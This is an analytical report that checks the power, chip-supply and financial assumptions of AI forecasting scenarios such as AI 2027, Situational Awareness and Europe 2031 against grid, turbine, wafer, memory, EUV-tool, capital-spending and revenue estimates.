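EPRI's range for the largest training run comes almost entirely from one growth rate. The study starts from a trend-line value of 80 MW at the beginning of 2025 and multiplies it by 2.2 to 2.9 a year. It gets those rates by dividing growth in training computation by gains in efficiency and run length. Five years of growth gives 4.1 to 16.4 GW. But the largest actual run at the time drew about 150 MW, and starting there would give 8 to 31 GW. EPRI did not model limits on supply and considers it unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030.

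RAND and EPRI both draw on an Epoch AI estimate that chip production could grow by 70 per cent a year, yet RAND projects 327 GW for 2030 and EPRI 140 GW. EPRI applies the 70 per cent to total capacity, so 10 GW in early 2025 becomes 142 GW five years later. RAND appears to apply it to the capacity added each year. If data centres add 10 GW in 2025 and each year's addition is 70 per cent larger than the last, the total is 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030, both within 5 per cent of RAND's figures. Recent sales also fit this kind of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year, which implies about 1.8-fold growth in the electrical power they need if efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year.

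The IEA is much more cautious, expecting data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030 and use at AI-focused sites to triple. It considers faster growth less likely because equipment and grid connections are in short supply. Goldman Sachs expects US demand to double in two years. A constant load of 66 GW would use 578 TWh in a year, three-fifths of the IEA's 2030 total for data centres worldwide.

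Part of this gap comes from method. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* explains that estimates based on installed capacity depend heavily on assumptions about how much of it operators use. Goldman Sachs applies its 70 per cent utilisation rate to all capacity, but the IEA points out that operators fill new data centres gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, so Goldman Sachs probably overstates consumption. The IEA's path for AI still looks low, because Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2025, and chip sales are growing fast enough to support that.

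### Grid connections and gas turbines

A developer who wants power from the grid has to apply to connect, wait for engineers to study the effect on the network, and often pay for upgrades. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the processing time for connections of 200 megawatts or more at over 55 months. A developer who applied in December 2026 would wait until at least mid-2031, after nearly every date in the scenarios. Developers who already hold a place in the queue, or can reuse an old industrial connection, have a large advantage.

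Better use of the existing grid could shorten the wait. Utilities build for peak demand, so much of the system stands idle at other times. Epoch AI cites a study by Norris and colleagues (2025), which found room for 76 GW of new data centres if those centres agreed to cut their electricity use for about 22 hours a year. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could free 92 to 297 GW by 2030, including 65 to 130 GW from faster connections and fuller use of connections that power plants already have. The 297 GW figure adds up the best results for four groups of reforms, so reaching it requires all four to succeed within about four years.

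The alternative is to generate power on site, usually with natural gas. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness makes the most detailed case for this. The Marcellus and Utica gas fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough gas to generate about 150 GW continuously, or 250 GW in the most efficient plants. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in ten months. Aschenbrenner expects building the power plants to be harder than supplying the gas, but estimates that they would cost about $100 billion and take two years to build.

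There seems to be enough gas and money, but not enough turbines. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean report in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that the three largest makers expect to sell about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, for roughly $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's price is therefore about right, but a single 100 GW cluster would use all the turbines those companies expect to sell in five years.

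The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant must build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than its load requires, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. On that basis, 100 GW of data centres would need 130 to 170 GW of generators. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, so new buyers also face a growing queue. Developers have started land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite. The agency expects such plants to provide around 15 to 27 GW for data centres by 2030.

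Supplying a gigawatt of constant power from solar alone takes 4 to 7 GW of panels, many batteries and up to 20,000 acres, though Patel and Dean mention a denser layout that might need only 6,000. A large nuclear plant takes about a decade to build, so any reactor that supplies power in a 2030 scenario must already be running or well under construction.

### Splitting a training run between sites

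A region with several gigawatts of spare power seldom has it all in one place. The largest US power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. If a training run had to happen on one site, local supply would limit its size long before national supply did.

Epoch AI's 2025 study tests whether companies could avoid this limit by spreading a 10 GW run over 23 sites in the eastern US, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training data. The sites then exchange corrections over a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre and update their copies together. Processing a batch takes about 4.8 seconds. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, the exchange adds about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds for signals to travel through the fibre, so a 100-day run would take at most five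 days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

The design is ambitious but has precedents. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a smaller model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Companies still prefer large campuses, because a long network adds points of failure and each site needs its own permits. Epoch AI expects them to split training across sites only when they can't find enough power in one place.

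Because a cluster can be split across sites, total supply matters more in an audit than the size of the largest site. A scenario with a 10 GW cluster in 2028 no longer fails just because no town can host the whole cluster. But splitting a cluster doesn't reduce its electricity use. At Epoch AI's average of about 435 megawatts per site, a 100 GW cluster would need about 230 sites, and it would use more than the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues found in the existing grid.

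### Paying for speed

One argument against treating power as a firm limit is that AI companies could afford to pay much more for it. Patel and Dean put power generation at about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost and chips at 60 to 70 per cent, so doubling the price of generation would raise the total by only about 7 per cent. If AI companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of turbines, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending at its current rate.

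Idle chips strengthen the case for paying more to get power sooner. The campus described earlier costs $41 billion per gigawatt, including $28 billion for computing equipment. If the equipment loses its value over three years, each month without power wastes about $0.8 billion. Generation accounts for 7 per cent of the total, or $2.9 billion, so paying double for it is worthwhile if the power arrives about four months sooner. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins et al., modelled data-centre investment and found that time to power mattered most to builders, ahead of the energy costs and tax incentives that policy debates emphasise. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes developers of training sites moving to regions where they can get power sooner, including states that previously had almost no data centres.

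The 7 per cent figure may be too low. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. If chips are 65 per cent of a data centre's total cost, the power infrastructure is 26 per cent, and doubling that cost would be a serious expense.

A stronger reply is that suppliers respond slowly whatever the price. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s, when forecasters expected electricity demand to soar, and the slump that followed almost bankrupted them. A new factory normally has to earn back its cost over decades, and the makers doubt that AI demand will last that long. Patel and Dean think AI companies could overcome this by paying enough to cover the factory within a few years. The factory would still take time to build, and until it opened, a high bid would move one buyer ahead of another without increasing the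 number of turbines.

Each argument is right about a different period. Extra money offered in 2026 can do little to increase the total supply of turbines in 2027, but it could increase supply a lot by 2030 if AI companies sign long contracts soon. In the meantime, it can also speed up cheaper measures, such as batteries and agreements to cut electricity use at peak times.

### Verdicts on the scenarios

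The first power figure in *AI 2027* is plausible. OpenBrain has 2 GW online in late 2025, and Patel and Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 3 GW between them that year.

The scenario's world total of 62 GW for the end of 2027 is too low. Adding the 50 GW needed by the chips made in 2026 and 2027, on Dean's own figures for output and wattage, to Epoch AI's 30 GW gives about 80 GW, less a few gigawatts for retired chips. If four-fifths of the new chips go to the US, as Dean's figures imply, American data centres must add about 40 GW for AI in two years. Goldman Sachs expects them to add 50 GW for all purposes, after allowing for delays and cancellations, with almost three-quarters of that arriving in 2027. So the scenario's power demand is feasible by the end of 2027, but only if AI takes about 80 per cent of the new capacity, and a poor year for construction would push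 it into 2028. Its training runs are easier to power. The last one in 2027 uses about 2.9 million H100e, or 1.8 GW, within the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI projects for 2028.

*Situational Awareness* projects AI clusters of 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, but the recent trend matches only the first of these. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Starting from Colossus's 150 megawatts in August 2024, that trend reaches 1 GW at the end of 2026, 10 GW in the second half of 2029 and 100 GW in mid-2032. A company could still assemble 10 GW in 2028 by linking several sites, so that projection is plausible. A 100 GW cluster in 2030 is implausible because it would use a fifth of average US electricity output and require more turbines than the main manufacturers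 expect to sell in five years.

The correction from the accounting checks makes the cluster more plausible by reducing the power for its 100 million H100e to 27.5 GW. That is above EPRI's range for 2030 but within Epoch AI's older range for a distributed run, so the cluster is unlikely by 2030 but possible. The series' wider claim is that AI will use as much electricity in 2030 as the US now produces, which is an average of about 485 GW. RAND's 327 GW, the highest projection among these studies, is well below that.

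Of the three scenarios, Europe 2031 has the most doubtful power figures for the years after 2028. Its compute supplement forecasts 373 GW for 2031, with growth down to 1.25-fold a year by then, which implies about 300 GW in 2030. At 70 per cent of peak, 300 GW would use 1,840 TWh a year, almost twice what the IEA expects for all data centres. RAND's projection is slightly higher than the scenario's, but RAND extrapolated chip supply and did not forecast what grids could deliver. The US share, a little under 70 per cent, comes to about 255 GW in 2031. Adding that much in five years would take most of the power RAND thinks US reforms could free, even at the top of its range. Unless those reforms begin soon, the US is more likely to reach that total in 2033 or later. Europe's 21 GW is much less, slightly more than the peak load of the Netherlands, but the same connection delays could hold it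 back.

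## Supply-chain estimates: the chips, packaging and memory a scenario needs

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre takes less than one. Given those construction times, most of the chips in a scenario set in 2027 have to come from factories that were running or under construction by 2025.

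### From lithography to servers

Production starts with a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. A lithography tool shines light through a mask, a kind of stencil, to print one layer of a circuit. The factory then adds and removes material before printing the next layer. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process has about 70 printed layers, and about 20 of them need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tool. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing.

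SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC joins these stacks to the computing dies using its advanced packaging process, CoWoS. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains, CoWoS places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Server makers mount the finished packages on circuit boards, add ordinary processors and networking, and assemble the racks.

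A chip needs every one of these inputs, so the slowest stage sets the output. If a stage has yearly capacity C, AI gets a share s of it, and a gigawatt of data centres needs an amount r, then

gigawatts per year = the smallest value of C × s / r across all stages.

The share s explains why the binding constraint moves. Once AI takes most of a stage's output, only new construction can increase AI's supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced computing dies. That year the designers could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they could get much more packaging only if TSMC built more capacity.

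### The production model in AI 2027

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* splits growth in computing power into better chips and more chips. Performance per unit of silicon improves 1.35-fold a year, and the amount of silicon grows 1.65-fold. Dean derives the second rate from capacity for packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which both grew about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. TSMC then planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow at the same rate. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but divided that growth factor by 1.2, giving about 1.65, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

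Wafers don't limit output in this model until after 2027, when they slow growth in chip production to about 25 per cent a year. AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023. Dean judged a wafer shortage "very unlikely" before 2027, reasoning that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of that capacity by then.

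The shortage arrived within a year. In March 2026, the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang) named 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI hardware. It forecast that AI would take just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output that year and 86 per cent in 2027. Dean had treated the 5 nm and 3 nm lines as one pool, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to 3 nm at about the same time. Spare 5 nm capacity doesn't help a company whose new chip uses the 3 nm process.

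TSMC can't quickly add 3 nm wafers because it has run out of cleanroom space, the filtered halls where the tools stand. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its third-quarter earnings call, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. It has moved up production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and added another 3 nm factory in Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. Neither will add many wafers before the end of *AI 2027*'s main plot.

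The packaging shortage has eased, as one would expect of a stage with short lead times. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with the shortfall narrowing from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent over the year. Chip designers can also send packaging work to other firms, including Amkor and Intel. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply, along with TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes.

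### The memory shortage

Dean was right about memory. The IEA reported in 2026 that a shortage of HBM had developed over the previous six months and expected it to last at least until the end of 2027. Dylan Patel traces the shortage to low prices, which led memory makers to lose money in 2023 and build no new factories for three to four years. He says they will have no room for more tools until late 2027 or 2028. They are now spending heavily. ASML expected its system sales to memory companies to rise by more than 75 per cent in 2026, according to Statementdog's summary and transcript of its July call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

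In the meantime, more HBM mostly means less memory for everyone else. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the latest generation. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the bits of memory that buyers want in 2026. At three to four times the area per bit, it would take about a quarter of all DRAM wafers.

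The obvious source of more HBM is the memory that now goes into phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in consumer device sales would free memory bits equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. But the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, enough to meet 20 to 27 per cent of that demand. Their central forecast is a fall in sales of only 10 to 15 per cent. Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than before, because ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts.

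### Wafers for 33 gigawatts

In Dean's table, 33 GW of AI data centres are added in 2027, using 25 million H100-sized chips. If each wafer yields 28 usable chips of that size, TSMC would have to process about 0.9 million wafers. Dylan Patel's figures for what it takes to make a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips give another way to estimate the number of wafers.

| Input | Per gigawatt | For 33 GW |
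|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 55,000 | 1.8 million |
| 5 nm wafers | 6,000 | 0.2 million |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | 5.6 million |
| EUV passes | 2 million | 66 million |
| EUV tools, running for a year | 3.5 | about 115 |

The number of wafers determines how many EUV tools are needed. At 20 EUV passes each, 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes, and the 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so 2 million passes take 3.4 tools, close to Patel's 3.5. The tools last many years, so the same 3.5 can support another gigawatt the following year.

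Patel's ratios give 2 million advanced wafers for the computing dies and related chips, more than twice the 0.9 million from Dean's chip count. Dean rates a Rubin as six H100e, so the 60 million H100e made in 2027 would be about 10 million Rubins. Dean's count therefore implies 11 Rubins per wafer, while Patel's ratios imply five. Chiam and colleagues are closer to Patel, estimating that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers intended for 3 nm smartphone chips in 2026 could make about 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. But their estimate comes from Patel's own firm, so it isn't independent support.

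Part of the gap probably arises because Dean counts only AI chips, while Patel's figure covers the wafers for a whole gigawatt of data centre capacity. Besides AI chips, a Rubin server needs 3 nm silicon for its ordinary processors, network switches and optical links. Dean and Patel may also define a gigawatt differently. If Patel means the power reaching the racks, and racks take 78 per cent of a site's power, as Bernstein estimates, Dean's 33 GW of whole-site capacity would need 1.6 million wafers instead of 2 million.

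Defects can't explain all of the remaining difference. The largest die a lithography tool can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 of those fit on a wafer. Dean expects a Rubin to contain as much silicon as 2.4 H100s, so a wafer would yield about 25 Rubins if every die worked. Using 28 H100-sized chips per wafer already assumes that more than half are lost. Getting only five Rubins from a wafer would mean losing four-fifths, so Patel's ratio must either include a lot of silicon outside the AI chips or be too high. Patel gives no breakdown, so an audit should use a range of 0.9 million to 2 million.

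### Whether AI 2027 could get its chips

The supply of 3 nm wafers looks just about sufficient. If smartphones take 437,000 wafers in 2026 and AI takes just under 60 per cent of the total, TSMC must be making more than a million 3 nm wafers that year. If AI took 86 per cent of that output in 2027, it would nearly meet the low estimate of 0.9 million. The high estimate is harder to meet. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel uses a round figure of 150,000 wafers a month. If AI got 86 per cent of that, it would have 1.5 million wafers a year, enough for 28 GW at Dylan Patel's ratio, which is 5 GW short of the high estimate. Older chips made on 5 nm lines could supply some of the difference.

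Packaging shouldn't limit the scenario. TSMC's largest packages are now about five times the area of the largest printable die, and roughly a dozen fit on a packaging wafer. At TrendForce's rate for the end of 2026, TSMC could make at least 17 million of these packages a year before losses to defects, compared with the 10 million Rubins that Dean's figures imply.

Memory is the most likely cause of a delay. Dean's chip area grows 1.56-fold between 2026 and 2027, but each Rubin has 1.2 times the silicon of its predecessor, so the number of chips would grow about 1.3-fold. Each Rubin also carries 50 per cent more HBM than the original Blackwell, the previous generation, so HBM supply would have to almost double if most of the 2026 chips were original Blackwells. Without new factories, HBM's share of DRAM wafers would rise from a quarter to nearly a half in one year, taking much of the memory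 now used in phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

A shortage on that scale would delay the scenario by months. If a lack of memory kept 2027 output a fifth below Dean's 60 million H100e, the world would end the year with 88 million H100e instead of 100 million, and factories would need about three more months to make the rest. Sales have also started from a slightly higher base than Dean projected. The chip supply in *AI 2027* is therefore plausible for late 2027 or early 2028, even though Dean misjudged the risk of a wafer shortage.

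### The EUV ceiling in Europe 2031

Dylan Patel expects the constraint to move to EUV tools by 2028 or 2029. ASML, which makes the tools, depends on more than 10,000 suppliers, some of which make parts almost by hand. The optics firm Zeiss, for example, supplies about 18 nearly perfect mirrors for each tool. Patel estimated that ASML could make 70 tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Together with the 250 to 300 already in factories, these would bring the total to about 700 at the end of the decade. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could support 200 GW of new AI capacity a year if they made nothing else.

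Europe 2031 builds on this estimate when it checks its 373 GW forecast against half of the tools' possible output, but the forecast and the output seem to cover different periods. At Patel's ratio, the full output of 780 to 870 GW takes about 2,700 to 3,000 tool-years, where a tool-year is one tool running for one year. A fleet that grew steadily from 250 or 300 tools to 700 would need six years to provide that, up to the end of 2031. The forecast appears to end a year earlier, because if 30 GW grows 2.2-fold in 2026 and the yearly growth factor then falls smoothly to 1.25, capacity reaches 376 GW after five years, at the start of 2031.

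Over those five years, Patel's fleet could make chips for about 640 to 715 GW, half of which is 320 to 360 GW. If chips last four years, all the chips running at the start of 2031 must have been made in 2027 or later, so the scenario needs factories to make 373 GW of chips from 2027 to 2030, on top of about 36 GW in 2026. The total is about 410 GW, or 57 to 64 per cent of what the fleet could make. Europe 2031's forecast therefore narrowly fails its own test at a 50 per cent share.

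A share of about 60 per cent is high but believable. AI is already on course to use most of TSMC's 3 nm output, and Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rise. AI would need a similar share of the EUV tools that make memory and other advanced chips.

ASML has also raised its plans since the interview. ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools that year, planned 30 per cent more for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028. Output would then be about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, reaching Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. By October ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure because its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

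These extra tools make little difference by 2031. If ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 to 2030, the five-year ceiling would rise by about 25 GW, because the tools already installed would make most of the chips and a new tool takes many months to ship, reassemble and test.

Faster tools would matter more, since an upgrade can raise the output of the whole fleet. Patel left such gains out for simplicity, although ASML is working to double the light source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average tool handled 20 per cent more wafers over the five years, the ceiling would be about 770 to 860 GW and AI would need only about half of it. Europe 2031's 50 per cent share would therefore be enough only with a productivity gain that the scenario doesn't mention.

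The ratio of 3.5 tools per gigawatt will also change as chips do. In Dean's table, silicon the size of one H100 needs about 870 watts of whole-site power in 2023 and 1,320 watts in 2027. Chips from the same number of wafers therefore use about 50% more power, which lowers the ratio. More memory per chip raises it, and Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next design, carries about four times as much HBM as Rubin. The net effect by 2031 is hard to predict.

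Computing can also grow under a fixed ceiling in gigawatts if chips become more efficient. If computing per watt improves by Dean's 1.26-fold a year, a gigawatt of new chips in 2031 will do about 2.5 times as much work as one in 2027. Europe 2031 could miss its 373 GW and still have the computing power its plot requires if chips improve faster than it assumes.

### Ways around a shortage

Dwarkesh Patel objects in the interview that earlier bottleneck forecasts failed because companies found substitutes, such as on-site turbines when the grid had no spare capacity. Chipmakers could likewise return to 7 nm factories, which can work without EUV tools. The A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion operations a second, compared with a little over 1,000 trillion for a newer Blackwell chip at the same numerical precision. Some of that threefold gap comes from better design, which engineers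 could apply to 7 nm chips.

Dylan Patel replies that the gap is much larger in use, because a big model runs on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. When the required speed is high, Blackwell systems deliver about 20 times the performance of systems using Hopper, the H100's generation, on two large Chinese models. But Hopper and Blackwell use the same class of manufacturing process, so this gain reflects better networking and packaging more than smaller transistors. Patel concedes that some of those improvements would also work with 7 nm chips. In an extreme shortage, older factories could probably add capacity, with each unit of useful work taking much more power and money.

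Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM looks less promising. Ordinary DRAM would yield up to four times as many bits per wafer, but it moves data much more slowly. One HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge moves 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processors would sit idle most of the time. Patel also doubts that customers would accept slower models, because AI companies could already offer slower models at a steep discount and don't.

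These substitutes wouldn't be enough to support the largest claim in *Situational Awareness*, that AI in 2030 will use as much electricity as the US now produces. An average draw of 485 GW needs about 690 GW of capacity if data centres run at 70 per cent of peak. At Patel's ratio, making the chips for that capacity would take nearly everything the world's EUV tools could produce from 2026 to 2030, leaving almost no advanced chips for phones, PCs or cars. Chips for the 100 GW cluster would occupy 350 tools for a year, about half the 2030 fleet, or 175 tools for two years. EUV capacity alone wouldn't rule out the cluster, but one company would have to secure at least a quarter of the world's advanced chipmaking.

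## Financial tests: capital spending, revenue and borrowing

Even with enough power and chips, companies have to pay for the data centres. In Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*, the world spends $1 trillion on them in 2027, or about $1.3 trillion with realistic building and power costs. To test this spending, an auditor works out how much customers would have to pay for AI each year to justify it, then checks whether companies could raise the money before those payments arrive.

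### The payback test

A data centre pays for itself if it earns enough each year to cover the ageing of its equipment and give investors a return. Let K be its capital cost, L its useful life in years and r the yearly return that investors require. Let m be the margin before depreciation, meaning the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff but before any charge for ageing equipment. The yearly revenue needed is

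R = K × (1/L + r) / m

If Dean's $1 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years, the equipment loses $200 billion of value a year. A 10 per cent return for investors adds $100 billion a year. At a 60 per cent margin, the owners need revenue of $500 billion a year for five years to have that $300 billion left after running costs.

| Asset life (years) | Yearly loss of value ($ billion) | Revenue needed a year ($ billion) |
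|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 722 |
| 4 | 250 | 583 |
| 5 | 200 | 500 |
| 6 | 167 | 444 |

Dean assumes that chips last four years. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of company reports, Google generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years and data centres over seven to 40. Using six years for everything instead of four lowers the target by about a quarter.

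The simple formula sets the revenue target a little too high. If a third of the money buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the target falls from $500 billion to about $420 billion. The formula also charges a return on the full sum every year, although the owners recover part of it as they go. Treating the $1 trillion as a five-year loan with equal repayments corrects for this and gives $440 billion. The margin matters more than either correction, since a margin of 40 per cent would raise the target to $750 billion.

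An auditor shouldn't take m from an AI developer's published profit margin. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, but this is what remains after it pays rent for computers. The rent already covers the computer owners' depreciation and profit, so using 15 per cent would count both twice.

The $500 billion covers only one year's spending, but revenue must also cover the cost of older chips. Dean's spending figures for 2023 to 2027 add up to $2.4 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, all of it is still in use at the end of 2027 and must bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. The leading company uses a fifth of the world's AI computing by then, so its share of the target is about $240 billion a year.

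Dean gives the leading company $140 billion of revenue in 2027. Its sales triple during the year, so by December its run-rate revenue (the latest period's revenue scaled up to a year) would be about $235 billion. It therefore almost passes. Including the missing building and power costs raises its target to $270 billion, which it would reach about two months after December at the same growth rate. The other companies would together need nearly $1 trillion of revenue, and Dean gives no figure for them. Some of that revenue would come from advertising, because Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose adverts and recommend videos.

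### Spending in 2026

Actual spending has kept up with the scenario. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion, and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they would reach that range if they repeated the third quarter's $210 billion in the fourth.

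About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to warehouses and other things outside its cloud business. If we subtract a third of Amazon's total for the year, the four companies together spend about $650 billion, compared with Dean's $600 billion for AI data centres worldwide. The $650 billion includes some spending on ordinary cloud services but excludes Oracle, xAI, smaller cloud companies and China. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

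Capital spending totals also miss some projects. ComSoc Techblog's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* describes how Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to finance its Hyperion data centre. Blue Owl paid about $3 billion for 80 per cent, Meta kept 20 per cent, and the venture sold $27 billion of bonds that run until 2049. The debt is on the venture's balance sheet rather than Meta's, so an auditor who relies on Meta's own accounts could miss most of the project.

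### OpenAI, Anthropic and the scenario's leading company

Dean has the leading company's revenue at $45 billion in 2026 and its run rate at $50 billion by the end of that year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a company whose revenue triples over a year should end it with a run rate well above that year's revenue, in this case about $75 billion. OpenAI, for example, had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 but a run rate of about $6 billion that December, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025). A fair comparison between a scenario and a real company therefore has to use the same measure for both, either yearly revenue or run rate.

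OpenAI's revenue run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). That matches Dean's run rate. But OpenAI began the year at about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), so its revenue for the whole of 2026 will almost certainly be less than $45 billion.

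Anthropic has overtaken it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months. If sales merely held at the October rate, the fourth quarter would add $20 billion, bringing the year's total to $53 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that news outlets reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September because someone had recalculated its revenue by Anthropic's method for investors.

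Dean's projection starts from OpenAI's revenue, so this comparison should use OpenAI's method. If partner sales inflate Anthropic's total as much as they would inflate OpenAI's, Anthropic's $53 billion would be about $38 billion by that method. The scenario's $45 billion falls between the two figures, which is a good result for a forecast from April 2025.

The scenario requires much more revenue in 2027, at $140 billion. To earn that much during the year, Anthropic would have to grow its revenue about 2.2-fold a year from its October level. Its run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, an annual pace of 2.4-fold, so it would meet the target if that pace continued. Under OpenAI's accounting method, however, Anthropic might need 3.4-fold growth. OpenAI would need nearly fivefold growth.

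Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144 per cent in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million.

Prices matter because the scenario's leading company devotes a shrinking share of its computing to customers. Dean has it earning $4 billion in 2024, while an average of 75,000 H100e served customers, or about $53,000 per H100e. In 2027, when research takes most of the computing, an average of about 1.8 million H100e must bring in $140 billion, or $78,000 each. Revenue per H100e has to rise by almost half, even though the hardware costs less than half as much as in 2024. A better model could justify the increase if it completed more valuable work with the same chips, but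 a price war would make the increase very difficult to achieve.

### Revenue growth records

A common objection to *AI 2027* was that no company had ever grown so fast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the scenario, measured how long large technology companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue.

| Company | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990–2018 | 28 |
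| Amazon | 1997–2015 | 18 |
| Google | 2003–2017 | 14 |
| Facebook | 2010–2021 | 11 |
| ByteDance | 2017–2023 | 6 |
| OpenAI (projected) | 2023–2027 | 4 |

The time falls by roughly 40 per cent per decade, so four years for OpenAI would be a record but still close to the trend. Five companies are weak evidence for a trend, especially as they are some of the most successful in history, and ByteDance strongly affects the result. Without ByteDance, the trend gives OpenAI between five and six years, so it would reach $100 billion in 2028 or 2029.

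FutureSearch didn't expect OpenAI to reach the scenario's $100 billion revenue run rate. In May 2025, FutureSearch's central forecast was $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. For the scenario, it worked out what $100 billion would require. In *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, two-thirds of that revenue comes from agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks or jobs, and revenue from agents grows 125-fold in about two years.

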